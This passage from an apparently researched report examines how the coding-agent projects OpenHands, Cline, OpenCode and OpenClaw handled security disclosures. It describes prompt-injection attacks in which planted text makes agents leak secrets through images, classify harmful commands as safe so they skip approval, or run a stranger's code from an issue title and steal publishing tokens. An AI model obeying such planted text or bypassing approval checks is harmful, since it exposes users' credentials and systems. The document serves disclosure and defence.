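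The project may have become better organised by 2026. Version 1.4.0 was still the latest on 2 March, so the fixed version and the advisory came out within about three weeks of each other, and users who read the advisory could install the fix. But without the date of the original report, outsiders can't tell how long the reporter waited.

### What the disclosure policy promises

OpenHands' *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is dated 28 October 2025, about eleven weeks after Rehberger's posts. The project moved to a new GitHub address that month, so the revision may have done little more than update the contact details, and it may not be a response to the posts.

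The policy asks reporters to email a security address and include the type of flaw, its possible impact and the steps to reproduce it. The company offers no payment. It promises not to take legal action against people who follow the policy, which requires them to act in good faith and avoid accessing other people's data and systems.

A dedicated address could prevent a repeat of March 2025 if someone monitors it. But OpenHands does not commit to fixing a flaw by any deadline or to publishing an advisory, and unlike LangChain in February 2026, it sets no target for a first reply. It also asks reporters to keep flaws confidential, with no time limit. A researcher in Rehberger's position would have to choose between staying silent indefinitely and publishing without a clear promise of legal protection.

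The policy has no rule about prompt injection either, so reports aren't automatically rejected, but reporters cannot predict whether the company will treat an injection as its own problem. In *OpenHands Joins the Open Secure AI Alliance*, a later post about an industry group, Brennan lists reporting and fixing vulnerabilities among the things that teams using agents must settle. By then more than 80,000 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, the project, so many people had an interest in how OpenHands itself handled reports and fixes.

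A later report was made in a public GitHub issue, which the vendor then deleted, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19022* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The August 2026 record describes another command-injection flaw, of medium severity, in code that OpenHands had used to send pull requests. According to the record, the affected file appears to be gone in version 1.7.0. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19022* lists the vulnerability database VulDB as coordinator and still links to the deleted issue, number 14903. The maintainers may have deleted it to keep details of an unfixed flaw from attackers, which would fit their request for private reports, but the deletion also removed any public reply they had given.

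## Cline: three rounds of reports and a compromised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent made by Cline Bot. Most people use it as an extension to their code editor, where it reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. Between May 2025 and January 2026, two researchers and one security company privately reported prompt-injection flaws to the project. None of them received a reply about the flaws within a month. The silence at OpenHands might have been a single lapse, but Cline's maintainers could have learned from each missed report before the next one arrived.

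### The image leak

Johann Rehberger reported the first flaw, along with other security problems, on 29 May 2025. It was the same kind of image leak he had found in OpenHands. Embrace The Red's *Cline* shows that text planted in a source file could make the agent read a file of secrets and send its contents out without asking the user.

He again recommended blocking images from untrusted sites, and also suggested turning off automatic approval by default. Requiring approval before the agent opens a file would limit what an attacker can reach, but a secret already in the conversation could still leak. Microsoft had promptly fixed a similar flaw in Copilot Chat a year earlier.

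Nobody assessed the private reports. After 35 days, someone opened a public issue on Cline's GitHub page complaining that "Security Vulnerability Reports are not being looked at". The issue was acted on and closed the same day, but no discussion of the flaws followed. Rehberger published his findings in late August, more than 90 days after his report, and left out the core of his planted text because Cline had not fixed the problem.

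The public issue got a quick response, but the private reports behind it remained unanswered. By early July 2025, at least one person at Cline had been in a position to know that security reports were going unread.

### Mindgard's four findings

At about the time Rehberger published, the AI security company Mindgard sent Cline four more reports. According to Mindgard's *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025), its researchers found the flaws in two days and reported them on 27 August. In three of the four, text planted in a project's files could make Cline send out a secret key or run an attacker's program without the user's approval. The fourth, a minor leak, was an error message that revealed the model behind a free service Cline offered under another name.

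The three serious flaws all came from how Cline handled approvals. Cline had the model classify each command as safe or risky, and by default it ran the commands classified as safe. Planted text could therefore make the model issue a harmful command and also classify it as safe, so that it ran without the user's approval. Mindgard had shown a failure in Cline's own software as well as the model's susceptibility to planted text.

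Mindgard emailed Cline's support address on 5 September, 14 October and 16 October and received no answer. On 28 October it asked on LinkedIn whether anyone had a direct contact at the company. Cline's vice-president of engineering replied by email the next day, 63 days after the original report, acknowledging the findings and confirming that Cline had dealt with the error message. The vice-president said Cline would update its documentation and guidance for the prompt-injection flaws, but did not promise to change the program.

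Mindgard replied that Cline should address the flaws itself and not rely only on the defences built into other companies' models. Cline did not answer that message or two later emails about Mindgard's plan to publish.

When Mindgard repeated its tests on 31 October, the attacks no longer worked. In two, the agent recognised the malicious instructions and refused, and in the third it did not follow them. These results are encouraging but weaker than a fix in code. The refusals might have come from a change to Cline or from the model, and Mindgard warned that variations might still succeed. Mindgard published its findings on 18 November, when Cline had still not published its own advisories on them.

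Cline replied to Mindgard once in 83 days and never told the researchers what it had changed. Hackread's *Cline Bot AI Agent Vulnerable to Data Theft and Code Execution* reported that the company had worked to fix the problems but "did not respond to the researchers accordingly", which a reader could take to mean that it never replied.

### A bot that read strangers' messages

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a bot to their GitHub page to reduce their workload. It used Anthropic's model Claude to read and answer each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the bot had permission to run commands.

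The security researcher Adnan Khan found the problem within days. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that a stranger could put instructions in an issue's title that led the bot to run the stranger's code. That code could then tamper with files that Cline's nightly release process reused and steal the tokens for publishing its software.

This flaw was in the maintainers' own use of an agent, not in the program their users ran, but the possible damage was greater. The tokens for nightly test versions could also publish ordinary releases. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs, and many of those copies would have updated automatically.

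Khan submitted a report through GitHub's private form on 1 January 2026 and emailed the company's listed security contact the same day. On 8 January he wrote to a Cline developer, after another researcher had tried to help by asking in the project's chat group. He messaged the chief executive on X on 18 January and emailed the company again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number. He published on 9 February, 39 days after his report, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026).

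Cline first replied the next day, thanking Khan and pointing out that production releases had required a maintainer's approval, which "helped reduce exposure". On 11 February the company called its response time "unacceptable" and accepted that Khan should not have had to publish to get the flaw fixed.

| | Image leak | Mindgard's findings | Issue bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | 29 May 2025 | 27 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
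| First reply about the flaws | None before publication | After 63 days | After 40 days |
| Publication | Late August 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 9 February 2026 |
| State at publication | Not fixed | Original attacks failed in a retest | Not fixed; bot removed within 30 minutes |

In all three rounds, Cline reacted quickly only when somebody complained in public. It responded to the GitHub issue the same day, to the LinkedIn post the next day, and to Khan's article in half an hour. The company clearly had people who could act, but apparently it had not assigned anyone to read the private reports, even after the public complaints of July and October.

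Cline's view of prompt injection also seems to have changed once its own credentials were at risk. In October the company had proposed better guidance for users. In its post-mortem, it wrote that giving a model command-line access in an automated process that reads untrusted text is equivalent to giving every GitHub user that access. Much the same reasoning applies when Cline reads a stranger's code and approves its own commands, although in that case the user has chosen the project and may be watching.

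### The wrong token

Cline began replacing its publishing credentials on 9 February. It successfully replaced those for the two online stores that distribute its editor extension. For npm, the registry that distributes its command-line version, someone deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline then checked an npm management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

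On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working credentials for npm and for one of the extension stores. Khan forwarded the message to Cline, which answered on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token and had found no unauthorised releases.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown party used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., revoked the right token, and told Khan, "You were right".

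The blog post *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) states that Cline had noticed the mistake by 11 February and replaced the credentials again. Cline's messages to Khan contradict this. On 11 February Cline believed it had finished replacing the credentials, and it reported the mistake only after the altered release.

Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that StepSecurity, an outside security company, flagged the compromised release after 14 minutes. Cline took much longer to replace it. An automated process had published and signed Cline's earlier releases, but this one came from an ordinary user account and had no signature. Cline had therefore adopted a safer way to publish without disabling the old one.

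### What "4,000" counts

The most quoted number from the incident also comes from StepSecurity. Likhith wrote that the altered version was downloaded "approximately 4,000 times" before Cline withdrew it. The blog post's headline described this as 4,000 developer machines, and LWN (2026), a news site about Linux and open source, repeated the figure as 4,000 installations.

The download figure doesn't show how many people were affected, because automated build systems fetch packages repeatedly, and so do services that copy or scan the registry. The figure is also close to Cline's normal traffic. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) includes an estimate from the security company Socket that the tool had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in an average eight hours. The number of affected people is unknown but probably well below 4,000.

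The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which is some independent evidence that the installations were real.

Security companies disagreed about the harm. Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly because it can run commands, read credentials and stay active in the background. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the altered package did not start its background service. Plate's assessment fits this package better. But the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords, so the damage was light because of the attacker's choice, not any safeguard at Cline.

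### What the advisory covers

Cline's advisory about the incident, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), covers version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool, lists 2.4.0 as the fixed version, and rates the severity as low. It does not mention the issue bot or prompt injection.

Khan's private report of 1 January was about the bot and came almost seven weeks before the compromised release existed, but some accounts credit him with reporting the release. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* describes it as "first reported by Adnan Khan" and gives the advisory's number. Likhith likewise credits Khan with discovering the incident independently, probably because the advisory names him as its reporter.

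The flaw Khan reported was open for 50 days before Cline removed the bot, and Cline had his report for 39 of them. A reader who mistakes the advisory for the response to that report would instead see a low-severity problem that the maintainers fixed in eight hours.

The low rating is defensible as advice to users, most of whom only had to remove an unwanted program, but it is a poor description of the breach as a whole. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, questioned the rating and called the severity "as high as it gets".

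### Did Cline change?

According to Cline's post-mortem, the company had removed the bot, stopped reusing stored files in any process that handled publishing credentials, and ended the use of long-lived npm tokens. Staff would now test whether a revoked credential still worked, and any future bot would have read-only access and no ability to run commands. The company still planned to create a formal process for security reports, with set response times and active monitoring of both private channels, and to have outside firms conduct an audit.

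Cline's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is now a public page that invites reports, though its short text gives no response times.

A flaw that Oasis Security published on 7 May 2026 provides better evidence. Cline's Kanban feature, a project board that runs on the user's computer, accepted connections from any website the user visited. A malicious site could read the user's work and type instructions to the agent. *Cross the Cline* (Layani, 2026) reports that Cline had fixed the flaw in version 0.1.66 of the board. Layani told Infosecurity Magazine that the team "responded very quickly" and was great to work with (*Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents*).

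This is a marked improvement on the previous year, and the account of it comes from the researcher, not the company. But Layani had found a missing connection check, which any maintainer would recognise as a bug. His experience suggests that somebody at Cline now reads the reports, though it doesn't show how the company would judge another report like Mindgard's.

Cline's public notices have been less reliable. OSV's *GHSA-5c57-rqjx-35g2* (2026), an advisory dated one day after Oasis published, lists no fixed version. OSV's *CVE-2026-44211* (2026), from 1 June, states that no patch was publicly available. This is probably because both records list the main Cline package, while the fix was in the separate package for the board. A user who relied on them would not have known which update to install. The record-keeping had improved by July, when OSV's *CVE-2026-59723* (2026) listed a fixed version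 for a very similar flaw in another Cline server. The team had made the same programming mistake in both products.

The Kanban board also ran the agent with approvals bypassed by default, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A year earlier, Rehberger had asked Cline to make its defaults stricter.

### Did publication help the attacker?

The altered release appeared eight days after Khan's article, and Bargury investigated whether the article had shown the attacker what to do. In a public archive of GitHub activity, he found a deleted issue that an unknown account had opened on Cline's page on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published. The issue's title closely followed text that Khan had used in his own tests.

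Khan had tested the attack on a copy of Cline's repository, and he confirmed to Bargury that the copy had been public "until recently". Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the flaw by watching Khan's activity on GitHub. Khan had also noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February, which is consistent with Bargury's explanation.

Nobody has identified the account's owner. Bargury suspects it was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the payload was harmless and the account had also attacked a test project that New Relic, a software company, had set up for bug hunters. The link between the January issue and the February release is an inference, although a strong one.

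If Bargury is right, the leak came from the private phase of the disclosure. Khan deserves some criticism for testing where others could watch. But Cline had his report for 27 days before the attacker arrived, and removing the bot at any point in that time would have prevented the theft. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) blames Cline's failure to act promptly, and the earlier date for the attack strengthens that argument.

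Khan's article then led Cline to replace the credentials for the editor extension, which has far more users than the command-line tool. If Khan had waited the customary 90 days, he would have published on 1 April, and whoever had taken the tokens could have used them for another seven weeks. The article also gave users precautions to take in the meantime, such as turning off automatic updates.

Publishing the article also carried risks. Khan described the attack in detail while the bot was still running, so for half an hour anyone could have copied it. The article may have prompted the person with the npm token to use it before it stopped working, though there is no evidence about why they waited until 17 February. A shorter warning that told Cline to switch off its issue bot might have worked just as well, but it would not have kept the flaw secret for long, because the bot's settings were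 in a public file.

Rehberger's case was different. He had gone three months without an answer, and staying silent would have helped only attackers who already knew about the flaw. Cline did not visibly respond to his article either, and an attacker could have used its general description while users waited for a fix. But he withheld the most useful part of the attack, and his readers learned that they should be careful with files from strangers.

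### The shrinking embargo

An embargo, the period of secrecy before a fix, protects users only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime. In 2026, maintainers described more ways AI could weaken this protection.

Stanley (2026), the maintainer who was tempted to give up secrecy for flaws found with AI, also speculated on the oss-sec mailing list that AI companies might train their models on researchers' conversations, which could help the next user find the same flaw. He did not know how long that would take, and asked whether shorter embargoes would reduce the risk. In a follow-up message, he said his projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but their private process was "bursting at the seams" under the number of reports.

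Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, described a much faster threat that August. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes his account that, about ten minutes after maintainers shared a patch for discussion, his website began receiving requests that tested for the flaw. Websites receive automated probes all the time, so the timing alone proves little. His own experiment is more convincing. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces his report that his AI agents could find the exploit when he knew only roughly what it was about. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his conclusion that projects need to patch and release faster.

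Secrecy offered even less protection in Cline's case. Another security company, Aikido, had already published a description of the general mistake that the maintainers made with their bot. Bargury also found several accounts testing for a related weakness in New Relic's project. An attacker could have recognised the problem from Cline's public files without any hint from Khan.

Delaying some details still gives users time to install a patch. For this reason, Anthropic's policy for flaws it reports to others is generally to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. It may shorten the wait if the details are already public or if earlier publication would help defenders against an attack in progress.

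That delay makes sense for the image leak, because a fix would have protected users only after they updated. The issue bot required no user updates. Cline's maintainers could switch it off themselves, and did so in half an hour, so a reporter could reasonably give a project days rather than months to deal with a flaw of that kind. A much shorter deadline would be hard on a small volunteer team facing a complicated repair. The team could reasonably ask for more time, but it would have to answer the report to do so.

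## OpenCode: permission prompts that are not a security boundary, and a ban on AI-written reports

On 17 November 2025, a security researcher emailed the makers of OpenCode about a serious flaw and got no reply. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent from the company Anomaly that runs in a terminal. The project disclosed the flaw publicly 56 days after the email, on 12 January 2026, in an advisory for CVE-2026-22812. *Cybershadow*, a page in the dbugs vulnerability database, credits a researcher who goes by that name.

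OpenCode automatically started a small web server on the user's computer that carried out commands without asking for a password. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22812 Detail* (2026), any program on the computer or any website could use the server. The flaw was not prompt injection, because an attacker did not need to mislead a model. But the case showed how OpenCode received security reports of every kind, and the policy that followed now also governs reports about prompt injection.

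### An unmonitored address

CyberShadow had followed the security policy of a different repository. GitHub's *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026) shows that the email address came from the policy for OpenCode's software development kit, which is tools for programmers who build on OpenCode. The main repository had no proper policy of its own.

The maintainer thdxr explained on Hacker News that nobody monitored the address, and called the missing policy "ultimately our fault". The team was receiving hundreds of issues a day through various channels and had "done a poor job" with security reports. It planned to commission audits and find money for a bug bounty.

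thdxr also said the team had fixed the flaw as soon as it heard about it. OpenCode's *Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026) lists 1.0.216 as the first fixed version. The maintainers stopped most websites from reaching the server, turned it off by default and soon added an optional password. One commenter objected that this left the burden with users, since anyone who turned the server on without a password was still exposed to other programs on the same computer.

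A second CVE, more closely related to prompt injection, appeared the same day. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-22813* (2026) describes how OpenCode's web interface displayed the model's answers without removing active web code. Anyone who could control an answer, for example through planted text, could therefore run a script in the user's browser. The mistake resembles the image leaks in OpenHands and Cline, where the chat window also rendered whatever the model wrote. OpenCode accepted the problem as a flaw in its own software and fixed it in version 1.1.10. The flaw scored 9.4 (critical) under the newest version of CVSS but only 6.1 (medium) under the previous one.

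### What the prompts are for

The main repository then got a policy, *Security*, in which OpenCode's maintainers state that they do not sandbox the agent. OpenCode can ask for confirmation before the agent runs a command or changes a file, but the maintainers describe this as a "UX feature" (user experience) that keeps users aware of what the agent is doing. They say it is "not designed to provide security isolation". They advise users who need isolation to run OpenCode in a container or a virtual machine, which separates it from the rest of the computer.

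The policy lists five kinds of report as out of scope:

- access to the server after a user has turned it on;
- "sandbox escapes", because the permission system is not a sandbox;
- the handling of data by the company that supplies the model;
- the behaviour of MCP servers that the user has connected;
- malicious configuration files, because users control their own configuration.

The first exclusion covers what remained of CyberShadow's flaw. Prompt injection is not on the list by name, so the handling of a prompt injection report depends on how it fits the listed categories.

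This wording still appears in forks of the repository. The official text may have changed, although The Hacker News quoted its exclusion for MCP servers in October 2026. Reporters must use GitHub's private form, and may email a security address if nobody acknowledges the report within six business days. The email option would have helped CyberShadow, provided someone monitors the new address.

### Reporting a command that nobody approved

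Suppose a researcher plants text in a web page, and OpenCode reads the page and runs a command that the user never approved. The maintainers' decision on the report would probably depend on why no permission prompt stopped the command.

| Why the command ran | Likely ruling |
|---|---|
| The user kept the default settings, which allow commands without asking | Not a vulnerability, because there was no check to fail |
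| The user had required approval, but the command avoided the prompt | Probably out of scope as a "sandbox escape" |
| The planted text came from an MCP server that the user had connected | Out of scope |
| A downloaded project included settings that allowed the command | Probably out of scope as a malicious configuration file |
| The text exploited an error in how OpenCode displays answers | Accepted, if the maintainers follow their decision on CVE-2026-22813 |

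The first ruling is consistent with the design, whatever one thinks of the defaults. The second is much harder to defend, because the user set a rule and the program broke it. OpenCode's *Permissions* documentation also encourages users to rely on such rules. It states that rules denying an action "always remain enforced" and explains how an organisation can block a command that a project's own settings would allow. An administrator could reasonably take that for a security control, but a researcher who found a way around it might then learn from the security policy that it was not intended as one.

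The maintainers do have a practical reason for the exclusion. Programmers can write the same command in countless ways, so software that tries to recognise dangerous commands will miss some, and if the maintainers promised an advisory for each one missed, they might have to keep writing them indefinitely. *Stop Using OpenCode*, a hostile blog post from July 2026, complained that the program recognised access to outside files by "ad-hoc string parsing". By November OpenCode had a scanner that refuses to run a command it cannot analyse.

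The maintainers could still accept such reports privately as ordinary bugs and fix them without claiming that the prompts provide isolation. Under the current wording, a reporter whose finding is out of scope must either drop it or post it in a public issue.

The exclusion for configuration files also assumes that users wrote them. People who download a stranger's project may get its settings along with its code, and they are unlikely to check either before starting the agent.

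### Issue 5076 and the default settings

In public issue 5076, a user who admired OpenCode asked the maintainers to make it safer by default. Under the proposal, the agent would ask before editing files or running commands, and it would install updates automatically only with consent. A screen at first launch would explain the risks and offer a choice between a cautious mode and a permissive one. The user worried that an attacker who compromised the update system or a model provider would gain a foothold on every computer running OpenCode with its default settings.

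The user also anticipated the reply that the team had considered prompts and found the program better without them because most people turn them off. The user thought this was not a good enough reason for a tool so powerful and widely used.

The maintainers did not adopt the main request. According to the version 2 documentation as of late November 2026, every agent still starts with a rule that allows all actions. OpenCode prompts the user when no rule applies, but with the default settings this never happens because the first rule applies to everything. The main exception is that OpenCode prompts the user before the agent's file-reading tool opens files whose names end in ".env", which often hold passwords. This exception does not cover the agent's shell commands, which the default allows.

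In April 2026, OpenCode asked by default before the agent used files outside the project folder, according to a lesson from the training company CodeSignal. By November, it no longer did. Users who know they need a rule for this can add a short one to restore the prompt.

### Do approval prompts protect anyone?

Some evidence supports the expected reply to issue 5076. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. But most of the actions an agent proposes are harmless, and a careful user would approve them too, so this figure doesn't measure how often people approve harmful ones.

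*Stop Using OpenCode* better explains how prompts fail. When the post's author refused a request from a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts), OpenCode stopped the subagent and lost its unfinished work. If "yes" is the only answer that lets the work continue, people will eventually approve something dangerous. The post concludes that "human fallibility should not be load-bearing" in a rule as basic as keeping an agent inside one folder.

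The developer of Pixir, a much smaller open-source agent, also decided against prompts by default. Pixir's *Permission model* (2026) estimates that the maintainer and most users of coding agents run them without prompts about 99% of the time, but offers no survey to support this. Pixir does confine the agent to the user's project folder and treats that limit as "a hard floor". OpenCode's defaults include neither prompts nor this confinement. OpenCode's maintainers describe the permission system as a way to keep users aware of what the agent is doing, but it can't do that when no prompts appear.

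Anthropic has moved away from asking users to approve each action. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company announced that an automated check would let safe actions proceed and block risky ones. In its own tests, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. Such a check can still make mistakes, but it avoids the fatigue people feel when answering repeated prompts.

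Anthropic and OpenCode largely agree on the limits of permission prompts. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that a command the user has approved can still write anywhere the user's account can, and recommends a sandbox to prevent this. Anthropic includes a sandbox with Claude Code, whereas OpenCode's users have to set up a container themselves. Prompts can help users who read them catch obviously wrong commands. OpenCode is right not to describe prompts as isolation, but its honesty would be more useful if the program also provided isolation.

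### A fix without an advisory

A report from August 2026 shows how Anomaly applies its exclusions. Pillar Security found that a malicious MCP server could run code on a developer's Windows computer when the developer signed in to the server. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) explains that the server supplies the web address of the sign-in page. On Windows, OpenCode passed that address to a helper that placed it inside a system command without making it safe. The flaw was ordinary command injection and did not involve a model.

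Pillar reported the flaw privately on 29 August. Anomaly fixed it on 28 September, mainly by updating the helper to a version in which the helper's developers had already fixed the problem. Poireault (2026) writes in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that Anomaly took about a month to acknowledge the report, and then called malicious MCP servers "outside their threat model". Pillar asked Anomaly to reconsider and request a CVE, without success. Anomaly described the public code change as a cleanup of the code that opens the browser, and did not mention security there or in the release notes.

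The flaw Pillar reported was fixed in the code within 30 days, much faster than those reported to OpenHands and Cline. But Anomaly also ruled the report out of scope, so the flaw got no CVE, and security scanners could not warn people still running an old version. OpenCode had more than 218,000 stars on GitHub by then. Pillar proposed a severity score of 9.8, but that is its own estimate, and the attack works only if the developer has added the server and starts to sign in.

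Anomaly argues that the developer chose to trust the server, but that trust has limits. Connecting a server lets it offer tools to the agent, and few developers would expect this to include permission to run code through a sign-in address. A server can also change hands after the developer has added it. OpenHands, by contrast, accepted its own command injection flaw as a vulnerability because the attack bypassed the normal channels for running commands.

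The Hacker News found that Anomaly had issued several advisories for other code-execution flaws in 2026, including one it had fixed in August. An advisory for this flaw would have taken little effort once the fix existed, and it would have told Windows users to update. The company could have added that it does not normally accept reports about MCP servers.

### The ban on AI-written reports

By June 2026, OpenCode's security policy opened with a warning that the project does not accept "AI generated security reports" and that submitting one results in an automatic ban. The maintainers wrote that they receive a large number of these reports and "absolutely do not have the resources" to review them all. A copy of the policy from February 2026 has the same threat model but no warning, so they probably added the warning between then and June.

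Their complaint about volume is credible. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, estimates that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once, and each report can take a maintainer two to eight hours. At two hours each, a hundred reports would take one person five working weeks.

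Most of that work used to be wasted. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, said in an early 2026 talk that about one in six security reports had once been real. LWN reports that the proportion had fallen to one in 20 or 30. If Robinson's estimate holds for curl, finding one real flaw would take 40 to 240 hours. In his slides, Stenberg listed lost sleep and worse mental health among the effects, and warned that the flood of reports "risks us rejecting real reports". A ban could shut out some real reports, but it could also keep maintainers from rejecting others by giving them time to read carefully.

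Stenberg suspected that curl's bounties of $500 to $10,000 per flaw attracted people who sent whatever an AI system produced, and he has since closed the programme. The bounty that thdxr hoped to fund in January might have brought similar reports to OpenCode.

But AI-written reports have become much better. In May 2025, curl announced that it would ban people who sent "AI slop" and said its maintainers had "not seen a single valid security report done with AI help" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *AI-generated security reports have shifted from spam to credible flood* summarises accounts of the change from three prominent maintainers: Stenberg of curl, Willy Tarreau of the network software HAProxy, and Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel. By early April 2026 the reports were mostly credible, and their number had risen from two or three a week two years earlier to between five and ten a day.

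Published advisories show the same pattern, and are better evidence than report counts because maintainers have acknowledged the flaws they describe. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source software for data centres, issued 20 advisories in one quarter of 2026, compared with two in all of 2025. It also cites an Endor Labs estimate that developers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of open-source flaws recently found and confirmed.

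By these figures, maintainers have more work, since a real flaw takes longer to deal with than a fake one. The ban also does more harm, because a project that rejects AI-written reports now turns away more valid ones than it would have a year earlier, while attackers can use the same models to find the same flaws. Duplicates reduce the loss a little, since another researcher may report the same bug in an acceptable form, but an attacker may find the bug first.

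CyberShadow's own advisory shows how hard the rule is to apply. According to a note at the end, Claude helped analyse the code, score the severity and write the text, while the researcher checked the flaw and tested the attack. The maintainers published this advisory themselves. Under their later policy, they might have accepted it as AI-assisted or banned its author for submitting an AI-generated report, because the policy doesn't define the difference.

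Researchers who disclose AI assistance by ticking the box on GitHub's private form risk a ban that they might avoid by leaving it blank. In July 2026, moderators of the oss-security mailing list faced a similar difficulty with messages labeled as sent by OpenClaw. One moderator asked whether a person might have reviewed such a message before it was sent. Schwartz (2026) doubted it, and hoped that other bots would "bother to announce themselves like that".

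Other projects have chosen narrower rules. Curl's 2025 rule required reporters to disclose AI use and answer follow-up questions, and it reserved bans for those who sent junk. LangChain rejects reports that come mainly from automated tools but does not threaten to ban the sender. OpenClaw gives low priority to any report without reproduction steps, a demonstrated impact and advice on a fix. The Open Source Security Foundation is preparing policy templates for maintainers, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

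OpenCode would do better to require evidence than to ban AI-written reports. Maintainers can check whether an attack works, but they can only guess who wrote the description. Checking still takes time, because a model can invent convincing test results and somebody has to run the test. CyberShadow had confirmed that the attack worked in Firefox, and that result was equally useful to OpenCode whether a person or a model had drafted the report.

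## OpenClaw's rule that prompt injection alone is not a vulnerability

Weak security reports also flooded OpenClaw, but its maintainers demanded more evidence instead of banning AI-written text. They wrote a rule that a report about prompt injection is out of scope if it shows only that the model was misled, and in scope if it shows that a login check, permission rule or sandbox failed.

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own devices, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24764 Detail*. Peter Steinberger started it as an experiment on a Mac in Vienna. A central program, the gateway, connects a language model to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Discord. The assistant can run commands, read and write files, fetch web pages and send messages as the user, so a typical installation can easily meet all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta. OpenClaw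 gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of relaunching under its current name in January 2026.

### What a report must show

OpenClaw's security policy assumes that planted text can manipulate the model, which is therefore "not a trusted principal". Protection has to come from login checks, rules about which tools the agent may use, sandboxing, approval of commands, and control over the computer. Under the policy, prompt injection "is not a vulnerability report unless it crosses one of those boundaries". *Security trust model*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, repeats the rule and lists injection-only reports among those the maintainers close as "no-action".

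OpenClaw's maintainers include command approvals on that list of boundaries, whereas OpenCode's maintainers treat permission prompts as a convenience. A researcher who gets a command past OpenClaw's approval step has a valid report. But OpenClaw's maintainers promise only to check the exact command and, where they can, the file it runs. They do not promise to predict everything the command might load afterwards, and they exclude reports that show only this gap.

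Every report needs eight parts: a title, a severity assessment, the impact, the affected component, technical steps to reproduce the problem, a demonstration of the damage, details of the environment, and advice on a fix. Reporters who want a quick decision should also provide:

- the exact file, function and lines in a current version of the code;
- the version they tested, and a working demonstration against the latest one;
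- a link between the damage and a documented trust boundary;
- a statement that the attack does not depend on hostile people sharing one gateway;
- an explanation of why none of the policy's exclusions applies.

Maintainers may close a report that lacks these. The policy also describes 18 kinds of report that they typically close with no code change. Several concern details of particular messaging services, but these apply to agents more generally:

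- prompt injection that does not get past any check;
- a feature that runs commands at the user's request, presented as a remote attack;
- a malicious plugin that misbehaves after the user has installed it;
- a complaint that people who share one gateway can see each other's data;
- a suspicious command that one part of OpenClaw notices and another misses, with no way around an approval or sandbox;
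- a scanner's finding without a working demonstration.

These requirements suit a professional researcher better than an ordinary user. Someone whose assistant has forwarded a private email to a stranger can describe what happened, but probably can't name the faulty function or propose a fix. OpenClaw explains on its trust site, a separate set of pages about its security programme, that asking for a fix filters out "scanner noise". That filter is weaker now that a model can produce line numbers and a plausible patch in minutes. Steinberger seems to want something simpler, writing on OpenClaw's blog that he would rather read a "slightly broken report with a real reproduction" than a perfectly formatted one with no substance.

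### How the exclusion changed

The maintainers originally excluded prompt injection altogether, as copies of the repository on other servers show. OpenClaw's early policy had only three exclusions: exposing the program to the public internet, using it in ways the documentation advises against, and "Prompt injection attacks". The maintainers changed the policy at 00:25 UTC on 24 February 2026, and that version still listed the third exclusion without qualification.

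The maintainers later narrowed this exclusion to "prompt-injection-only attacks" that lacked a "policy/auth/sandbox boundary bypass". They probably did so on or soon after 24 February. OpenClaw's *docs(changelog): reorder and backfill 2026.2.24 release notes* lists a clarification of the "personal-assistant trust model", and the revised policy contains both a new section on that model and the narrower exclusion.

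The new wording described what the maintainers were already doing. In early February, they had fixed a flaw that copied a Slack channel's topic into OpenClaw's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model treats as more authoritative than ordinary messages. Anyone who could edit the topic could try to instruct the assistant. OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) dates the public record to 19 February, when the flat exclusion was still in place. GitLab lists another report accepted before the change, about a flaw that let a stranger write text into OpenClaw's logs that an AI system might later read and obey.

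Neither flaw fits the rule perfectly. The Slack report showed that OpenClaw's own code had given a stranger's text more authority than it should have, not that a login check or sandbox had failed. The maintainers could correct this whatever the model did. They were right to accept the report, and the policy would be clearer if it named this kind of error.

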